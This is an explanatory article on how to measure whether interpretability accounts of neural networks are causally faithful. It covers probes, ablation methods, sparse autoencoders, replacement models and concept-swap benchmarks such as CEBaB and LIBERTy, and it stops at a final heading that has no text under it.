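# Measuring whether an interpretability account is causally faithful to a model

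## What does it mean for an account of a model to be causally faithful?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not write down what it learns, and nobody can read this directly from the numbers that make up the finished network. Researchers therefore write *accounts* of the network, which might describe the few parts that carry out a task or the steps that the network follows. An account is *causally faithful* to the degree that the causes it names are the causes of the network's behaviour. An account can sound convincing, and even predict the network's outputs well, without being causally faithful.

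### A network that researchers can change at any point

A network computes in stages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as a chain of three functions:

h1 = f1(x),  h2 = f2(h1),  y = f3(h2)

Here x is the input and y is the output. The numbers in between, h1 and h2, are *activations*. Large language models have many more stages, but the principle is the same. A researcher can pause the computation after f1, overwrite part of h1 with other numbers, and then run f2 and f3 as usual. A deliberate change like this to an activation or the input is an *intervention*. The same input and intervention always produce the same result.

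Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. In one sense, they already know all the causes of a network's behaviour. But a list of billions of multiplications does not explain that behaviour to a human reader, so researchers want a far shorter account that still gets the causal facts right.

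### The indirect object task

A standard test case is a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". English speakers continue it with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early, fairly small OpenAI language model, does the same. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

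That standard is lenient because it compares only two words. The average probability of the right name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task is about 80%.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names so far, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They tied these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the sentence to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

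This one piece of work contains two kinds of account, and there are at least three more in common use:

- A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out the task, such as the 26 heads.
- An algorithm is a procedure in human terms, such as the three steps.
- A concept direction is a pattern across many activations that supposedly stands for one concept, for example whether a statement is true.
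- A *proxy model* is a simpler model that stands in for the original because people can read it more easily.
- A text is a description in ordinary language, such as "this head responds to repeated names".

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that the choice among such objects is itself a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organized at whatever level their method happened to give a result. Neuroscientists have met the same problem in the prefrontal cortex, where they could still decode task variables from the remaining population after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for those variables.

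### Plausible accounts and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers had often confused the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning.

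Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

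Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers can measure everything in a network exactly, but they cannot directly observe what those numbers amount to as a process of reasoning.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

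Researchers often look for a concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the concept off a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and does not show that the model uses it.

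Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on small networks that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could recover the depth of nesting reasonably well (a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth), but removing the directions it had found did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. The model can therefore do without the directions that the probe found, but this does not show that depth information is unused, since further interventions suggested that it plays some part in forming the attention link.

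The same gap appears in a much larger model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke its direction down into features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then removed features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped:

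- Features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13% of answers when the researchers removed 16 of them, and 27% when they removed 54.
- Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%.
- Random features flipped 1%.

When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. The order stayed the same, but the probe-only features clearly had some effect.

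Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to objects, yet replacing those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacement had no effect.

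Proving that a component affects behavior does not establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention had disrupted other circuits downstream. An experimenter who saw only the first result would have overestimated the region's role in producing song.

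### Two accounts that no ordinary data can separate

A simple example shows the difference between predicting a model's output and identifying what causes it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers the function f(x1, x2) = x1, which takes two inputs and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, with both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half.

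Suppose two analysts offer rival accounts of this model. In account A, the output copies x1, and in account B, it copies x2.

| x1 | x2 | In the data? | Model's output | Account A predicts | Account B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both accounts predict the model's outputs perfectly on the data. Their *predictive divergence*, the distance between predicted and actual outputs when nobody intervenes, is zero, and more examples of the same sort would not change that. Their predictions differ only when someone changes one input alone. Account B is then wrong every time, and its *interventional divergence*, the distance between the effect an account predicts for an intervention and the actual effect in the model, is as large as it can be.

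Janzing and colleagues used the example to show how Shapley values, a standard method of assigning credit, go wrong. The method divides the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds. An analyst who observes that x2 is 1 can infer that the output is 1, but setting x2 to 1 while x1 varies as usual leaves the average output at 1/2. If the analyst fills in missing inputs according to what was observed, x2 therefore receives half the credit for an output that it does not affect, whereas it receives none if the analyst fills them in as an intervention would.

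Different properties often occur together in language. In every sentence of the indirect object task, for example, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the last clause. "Leave out the repeated name" and "leave out the subject" are different rules, but they give the same answer on every sentence in the task.

### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals can support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The paper's main example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests.

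Observation provides the weakest evidence that an account is causally faithful. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but the layer may not compute it. Something encoded in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal.

If overwriting a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening on that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other paths through the network may also produce refusals. The effect may also differ on new prompts.

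The top rung holds counterfactuals, which concern one particular run. For example, if a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris", we can ask what it would have output if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the hidden factors that shaped the actual run, make the change, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that copying an activation from one run into another performs only the middle step. They say counterfactual claims therefore remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", where controlled supervision roughly means data in which someone has varied the concept in a known way.

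This view seems too strict for questions about raw activations. Nothing in the network is random once the input is given, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and running the Eiffel Tower sentence with the Colosseum activation answers the question. The difficulty does arise for questions about concepts, such as what the model would have output if it had represented the tower as being in Rome. To answer that, a researcher must know which part of the activation stands for location and what else should stay the same. Most interesting accounts make claims about concepts. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when copying activations gives a true counterfactual.

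Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often researchers claim more than their methods can support. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as doing so. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and Joshi and colleagues grant that some of this wording may just be convention.

### The common form of every measure

The measures of faithfulness differ a good deal in detail, but Asiaee shows that they share a form:

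score = average of s(X, I), with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

X is an input and D is the stated distribution of inputs. I is an intervention and Π is the stated distribution of interventions. The function s gives each test a number between 0 and 1. If the account makes its own predictions, as an algorithm or a proxy model does, s can be the disagreement between the account's output and the model's under the same intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how often swapping a concept inside the model has the predicted result, fits this pattern.

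For a claim that some component matters, s is usually a recovered share. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then runs the corrupted prompt again with the component's clean activation put back:

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after the repair, the component has recovered half of the behaviour.

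Any such average comes from a finite number of tests and so needs a confidence interval. The choice of the distributions D and Π matters even more, and a score means little unless its author states both. Account B from the table names the wrong input. Its average disagreement with the model is 0 if Π never intervenes and 1 if Π changes one input alone in every test. If Π does so in a tenth of the tests, the disagreement is 0.1, and an analyst could truthfully report that B agrees with the model 90% of the time.

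### Three ways to remove a component

Researchers have many options when choosing an intervention, as *ablation* shows. Ablating a component means removing its information by replacing its activation, and researchers commonly use one of three replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average activation.

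Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set has to suit the question. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the task's templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", where no single answer is right. The task's own sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that clue.

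Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. Unlike an average, this is a value the component actually takes.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no account will be strictly faithful. An account is an approximation that loses information by design, so there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the model, and finding one shows very little. They ask for a graded notion of faithfulness that lets researchers call an account faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

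Geiger and colleagues turn this into a formula that leaves three choices open: how to compare the account's state with the model's, which interventions to test and how often, and how to summarize the results in one number. They leave these open because the right metric depends on what the account is for. An account may need to be perfectly faithful on some inputs for safety, while errors on other inputs matter less.

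The same test results can make an account look faithful or unfaithful, depending on whether disagreement is summarised by its average or its worst case. When Π changes a single input in one test out of ten, account B has an average disagreement of 0.1 and a worst-case disagreement of 1. The average is enough for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small usually picks a name, but someone who relies on an account to rule out a dangerous behaviour needs the worst case.

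## Does the account predict the model on inputs it was not built from?

The least demanding test of an account measures its predictive divergence, which is how far its outputs are from the model's when nobody intervenes. The result depends a good deal on how the analyst scores the difference and how new the inputs really are.

### KL divergence, answer agreement and loss recovered

*KL divergence* compares two whole probability distributions. If the model gives option i the probability p_i and the account gives it q_i, then

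KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

with the sum running over all the options. The result is zero when the distributions are identical. It grows without limit as the account's probability for something the model often outputs approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

*Answer agreement* is the share of inputs on which the model and the account have the same top answer. The two scores can point in opposite directions:

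| Model's probabilities | Account's probabilities | KL divergence | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 nats | no |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.23 nats | yes |

In the first row, the distributions are almost identical but the top answers differ. In the second, the top answer stays the same even though the KL divergence is nearly 300 times larger. Agreement suits a classifier whose users see only its top answer. A chatbot usually draws each word at random according to the probabilities, so it behaves quite differently when the top word has a probability of 0.9 than when it has a probability of 0.6, and agreement doesn't measure this difference.

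An account has to match the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small is right about 80% of the time on the indirect object task, so an account that always predicts the indirect object would score perfectly on the task but match the model only about 80% of the time. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement either. If a model and an account each get 80% of a set of two-choice questions right, they might agree on every question or on as few as 60% of them. Conversely, *Faithful to What?* (2025) warns that a simple copy of a network can match its outputs and still miss what matters for the task.

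*Loss recovered* is a common score for sparse autoencoders. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The analyst replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and measures the loss again:

loss recovered = (zeroed loss − reconstruction loss) / (zeroed loss − original loss)

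The zeroed loss is the loss with those activations set to 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an SAE scores 0% if it always outputs zeros and 100% if it reconstructs the activations perfectly.

Loss compares each version of the model with the text, not with the other version, so errors can cancel. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at the next, while the version with the reconstruction does the reverse. The average loss is the same, so loss recovered is 100%. But if there are only two possible tokens at each position, the KL divergence is 0.83 nats, far higher than in either row of the table.

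### New examples, new tasks and new distributions

An input can be new in several ways. For an account of how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, a new example might use a familiar sentence template with different names. A new task might be choosing the right pronoun, which could involve some of the same components. A new distribution keeps the task but changes the kind of input, such as using much longer sentences. High agreement between the account and the model is easiest to get on new examples, and it may not carry over to new tasks or distributions.

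Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how simplified copies of a model behave on inputs increasingly unlike its training data. They trained small two-layer language models on 200,000 strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one still open. An attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with *key* vectors at earlier positions and attending to the best match.

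They simplified this head in three ways:

- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions that capture most of their variation (singular value decomposition, or SVD).
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all of the attention to the best-matching position, where the original head spreads it a little (one-hot attention).

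The directions and clusters came from 1,000 training strings, whereas one-hot attention needs no data. On new strings with familiar bracket patterns, four directions were enough for the copy to match the model's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the model stayed almost perfect but the copy's predictions differed considerably, so an analyst who relied on the copy would have underestimated how well the model handles such patterns.

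The copy with one-hot attention matched the model well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the model was right about 75% of the time and the copy did slightly better. Outperforming the model also makes a copy unfaithful, even though it would improve a score based on loss or accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues trace the SVD and clustering failures to what these simplifications keep. The strongest directions encode coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. That may be enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones need finer information about depth that the simplifications discard.

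They then moved to four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code, and simplified one head at a time with SVD. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it consistently more often for new Java functions than for JavaScript, PHP or Go. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The worst case was simplifying a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the function. With 16 directions left, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the unseen languages. Agreement was also lower overall on characters that the original model got wrong, so counting only its correct predictions overstates how closely the simplified model matches it.

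The models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could widen the gaps.

Later work shows that different rules can give the same answers on new examples. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so checking the nesting and counting the brackets gave the same answers. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

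The researchers then tried strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(". Some models rejected them, some accepted them, and a few classified them by the first bracket alone. An account that described any of these models as a bracket counter would have scored at least 99% on new examples, but for some models it would have been wrong on nearly all of these misordered strings.

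### Substituting the account's output into the model

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools describe only part of a model, so researchers score them by substitution. They run the model up to some layer, replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. Although this overwrites activations, it still tests whether the model's outputs on ordinary inputs stay the same.

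A *transcoder* takes the input to an MLP, the block in each layer that processes every position separately, and predicts the block's output from a few active features. It can therefore replace the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the result of a computation. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a *replacement model*.

Barez and colleagues report that one such replacement, for an 18-layer language model, had the same top answer as the original on only about 50% of prompts from a large collection of text. Analysts often use a "local" version that keeps the original's attention patterns and adds a correction for the error at each layer. These corrections guarantee that it matches the original exactly on the prompt under study, so the match is not evidence of faithfulness.

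Other replacement models do much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That figure comes from the study's own prompts, 50 for each stage of the task it examined, while the 50% figure comes from general text. The models and transcoders also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the prompts.

Researchers have also built replacement models for images. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and compared the results on 512 prompts. The replacement preserved composition, object placement and style, and its errors were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) scores the activations themselves and typically finds that transcoders capture 89% to 95% of their variance. This score weights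 each part of the activation by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it affects the output.

Loss has its own problem of scale. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces, of which roughly 205 matter at any one position in a text. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces and 3.02 with only those that scored above 0.5 for importance on the given input.

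To put the loss increase of 0.31 in proportion, Bushnaq and colleagues found the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. A loss of 2.72 corresponds to 82% of the training compute, and 3.02 to 8%. A loss of 3.02 would look excellent on loss recovered, however, scoring 96% if zeroing had raised the loss to 10. Substituting an SAE with 16 million features into a single layer of GPT-4 gave a loss corresponding to 10% of the training compute. Comparisons between models by training compute are rough, because they assume that the training runs were about equally efficient.

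### Shifted text and rare behaviour

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs and transcoders on three kinds of text unlike their training data: newer web pages, financial filings, and prompts that tend to make models hallucinate. On new text, a model's activations vary along different directions, so a dictionary of features built for the old directions misses some of what the model now uses.

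On the hallucination prompts, substituting transcoders into GPT-2 small changed the loss by 0.047. Realigning the dictionary with the new activations cut this to 0.0014, which suggests that misalignment caused nearly all of the error. Misalignment seems to explain less of the error in larger models. For an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the same realignment only reduced the change from 0.065 to 0.060.

Even a change of 0.0014 can hide a serious failure. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on one token in 10,000, and substitution lowers the probability of its usual output there from 0.9 to 0.006. The account has then lost the behaviour almost completely. If that output is also the correct next token, the loss on it rises by 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005, about a third of the smallest error just quoted. An analyst who cares about a rare behaviour has to score the account separately on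 inputs where that behaviour occurs, as Friedman and colleagues did when they separated repeated words from other characters.

Another option is to search for the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to choose which of the supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, and by how much. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 40 after 320 steps. They argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but it isn't obvious when to stop the search.

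### Concept-based explanations of image models

Explanations of image classifiers often consist of concept directions, such as one for a wheel or a window, and a score for how important each concept is to each class. Such an explanation makes no predictions by itself, so testing it requires a *surrogate*, a rule that computes a prediction from the concepts. A sufficiently powerful surrogate can predict well even when the explanation is bad.

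Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a deliberately simple one called SURF:

score for class i = Σ (importance of concept k to class i) × (strength of concept k in the image)

They compare the result with the model on every class, using two measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the raw scores. The second is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities, averaged over images. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

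Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three whose order they knew in advance. They used a standard image classifier, and their perfect explanation was simply the weights of its own last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give worse scores as the explanation becomes more random. They also tried the surrogates from two earlier methods, ICE and C-SHAP:

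| Surrogate and score | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| SURF, answer agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| ICE, answer agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| C-SHAP, answer agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

The ICE surrogate ignores the importances, so random ones don't lower its score. The C-SHAP surrogate is a small network with about a million trainable parameters. It did far better with random concepts than with the perfect explanation, so its score mostly reflects the surrogate's training. The SURF rows show again that answer agreement can be weak evidence. With random importances, the surrogate still picked the model's top class 97.5% of the time, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

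Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods on this classifier, with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders did best, with 99.2% agreement and a probability error of 0.195. ICE had nearly the same agreement, 98.9%, but an error of 0.628. Part of the reason is another shift in distribution. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, and those concepts work badly on other images. SURF applies only to a model's last layer, where the model's own computation is also a weighted sum. In earlier layers, a linear surrogate could fail even if the concepts were right.

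### The same outputs from different mechanisms

Predictive divergence can rule out accounts that get the outputs wrong, but it cannot distinguish between accounts that get them right, such as the two accounts of f(x1, x2) = x1. In an extreme case described in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each. This lookup table would have no predictive divergence, but it would not explain anything about the model.

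Real dictionaries have a milder version of the problem. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, and that rare features vary the most. When Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, one design was slightly worse on the standard scores but substantially better at keeping concepts separate.

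A replacement model can also reach the right output because its parts compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for all four MLPs of their small model to match its final output. In one version, each transcoder read the original model's activations, and in the other, it read activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Under the conditions they were trained in, the first version raised the loss by 0.18 at best and the second by 0.32. Under the other version's conditions, the increases were 2.9 to 3.5 for the first and 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. Faithful copies of the MLPs would have done about equally well under both conditions. The loss increase for Bushnaq and colleagues' own decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout, although the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained in.

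Better prediction can come with a worse result under intervention. On the hallucination prompts, Lim and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-2 transcoders on the new kind of text, which brought them closer to the model's predictions and cut the change in loss from 0.047 to 0.011. But removing the 32 features ranked most important then lowered the model's score for its output by less than before. On their normalized scale, the effect fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

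The bracket models of Li and colleagues are the clearest example of a feature that predicts behavior without causing it. Some of the models had attention heads that tracked whether a string was properly nested. These heads could be seen on ordinary strings, and models that had them were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new kind of string. But when the researchers erased the pattern by forcing attention to spread evenly, many of these models followed the nesting rule more closely than before. The most common type of head predicted the rule but weakened the model's use of it. Li and colleagues argue that such forecasts are valuable in their own right, and they are for someone who only wants to know what a model will do, but someone who removed those heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

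## Does the account predict what happens when a concept in the input is changed?

The rules "leave out the repeated name" and "leave out the subject" predict the same answer on every sentence of the indirect object task, but they can predict different answers on sentences with a different structure. In "John was hot and John was thirsty, so Mary gave a drink to", John is the repeated name and Mary is the subject of the last clause. The first rule predicts "Mary" and the second predicts "John", so GPT-2 small's answer will contradict at least one of them.

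In a *concept swap*, the researcher rewrites an input text so that one concept changes, runs the model on both versions, and compares the change in output with the change the account predicted. This measures interventional divergence without access to activations, so it works even on commercial models whose internals are private.

### Causal concept effects and error distance

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measure how much a concept matters for one text with the *individual causal concept effect*:

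effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the original text, x′ is the same text with one concept changed, and f gives the model's probability for each possible output. The effect is therefore a list of numbers, one per output. Averaging it over many texts gives the causal concept effect for the model as a whole.

Suppose a model classifies restaurant reviews as negative, neutral or positive. The original review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and the rewritten one is "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". If the model's probabilities go from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the effect of changing the food from excellent to terrible is the difference, (0.5, 0, −0.5).

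The *error distance* is the distance between this effect and the one the account predicted, so lower is better. Abraham and colleagues use three versions. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both.

| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
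| (0.25, 0, −0.25), right direction but half the size | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 0), right size but takes from the wrong class | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0.5), right size but backwards | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.14 |

The last row shows why a single distance can mislead. An account that has the effect exactly backwards still gets a perfect norm difference.

### Human rewrites of restaurant reviews

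Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 real restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote them so that the food, service, ambiance or noise was praised, criticized or not mentioned, while everything else stayed the same. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. The researchers then trained several models, including BERT, an early Google language model, to predict each review's overall rating.

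Changing the food from bad to good in a restaurant review raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. The same change to service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars but people's ratings by only 0.98. An account that put the effect of service at 0.98 stars would match people's ratings but underestimate the effect on the model by 0.44 stars.

Abraham and colleagues compared six published explanation methods with a simple baseline, *matching*. To predict how the model's output would change if a review described the food as bad instead, matching finds another real review with bad food and the same other aspects, runs the model on it, and takes the difference between the two outputs. Matching did best overall. Only two of the six methods, INLP and S-Learner, reached the best score on any of the three distance measures.

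The comparison was somewhat unequal because matching had access to the concept's new value, while several methods, such as TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did not. INLP also lacked this information but still tied for the best score on direction.

### Texts from a known causal model

People who rewrite a review have to guess what it would have said if the food had been bad. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, remove the guesswork by generating both versions from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that fixes how each concept depends on the others and on random noise. In their dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, one equation assigns the nurse's department:

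department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

The result is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race has codes from 0 to 3. For a woman with race code 1 and noise of 0.3, the sum is 1.1, which rounds to 1 and means intensive care. If her gender changes and the noise stays the same, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2 and means psychiatric care. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes an interview for each set of values, with the same background facts about the nurse, the same template and no randomness in its word choice. Because Toker and colleagues recorded all the noise, they can carry out all three of Pearl's counterfactual steps, including the first, which is usually impossible.

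In LIBERTy, the nurse's department can change along with gender, whereas CEBaB's crowdworkers held the other aspects constant. "The effect of gender" therefore means something different in LIBERTy than it would in CEBaB, and an account could be right about one kind of effect and wrong about the other.

LIBERTy's three datasets contain a total of 3,247 pairs of texts. The tasks are to predict workplace violence from nurse interviews, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and a job applicant's quality from a personal statement. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained three small models on the tasks and used two larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, without this training.

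Error distance is hard to apply to many explanation methods because they give importance scores on their own scales. Toker and colleagues therefore add *order-faithfulness*, which checks only whether an explanation ranks two concept changes correctly for each output. Suppose that worse food has the effect (0.5, 0, −0.5) and worse decor has the effect (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), with signs +, −, −. If the explanation scores the food change (4, 1, −5) and the decor change (1, 0, −1), the difference is (3, 1, −4), with signs +, +, −. Two of the three signs agree, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Random scores would get about 0.5.

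The table gives averages over the datasets and models, with error distance as the mean of the three distances:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by similarity in a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by similarity in an untuned model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewrites by a language model (Gemini-1.5-Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
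| Erasing the concept from activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again performs best, and the bottom two methods rank concepts no better than chance. However, the top method's average somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it finds similar texts with a DeBERTa model trained on the task, and one of the five models under test is also a DeBERTa trained on the task. Its error distance is 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o, where matching by predicted concept values gets 0.52.

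### What synthetic text costs

If GPT-4o fails to express a concept in the text, changing the concept changes nothing that a model could respond to. Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check for this, and the checkers could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details there. That would be a problem because race and gender are the concepts an auditor of hiring software would care about most.

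Human raters found the text fluent and rated the plausibility of the pairs 4.44 out of 5. These ratings do not show that a model would react the same way to human writing. A small change in GPT-4o's instructions may also change wording unrelated to the concept, and the measured effect would then include the model's response to that wording.

Synthetic data may also favour some methods over others. In earlier work on CEBaB, rewrites by language models beat matching, but in LIBERTy matching beats the rewrites. Toker and colleagues argue that language models scored well on CEBaB mostly because they edit as people do. But matching has its own advantage in LIBERTy, because it draws its candidates from the same equations as the test pairs. Gemini had no way to predict that a male nurse would move to psychiatric care in this synthetic data, so some of its error concerns the data and not the model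 under test.

In response to a related worry, Toker and colleagues argue that the equations need not be realistic, because faithfulness concerns the model, whatever it has learned. This is a convincing defence of the measured effects, but it gives less reason to expect the ranking of methods to hold on real text.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

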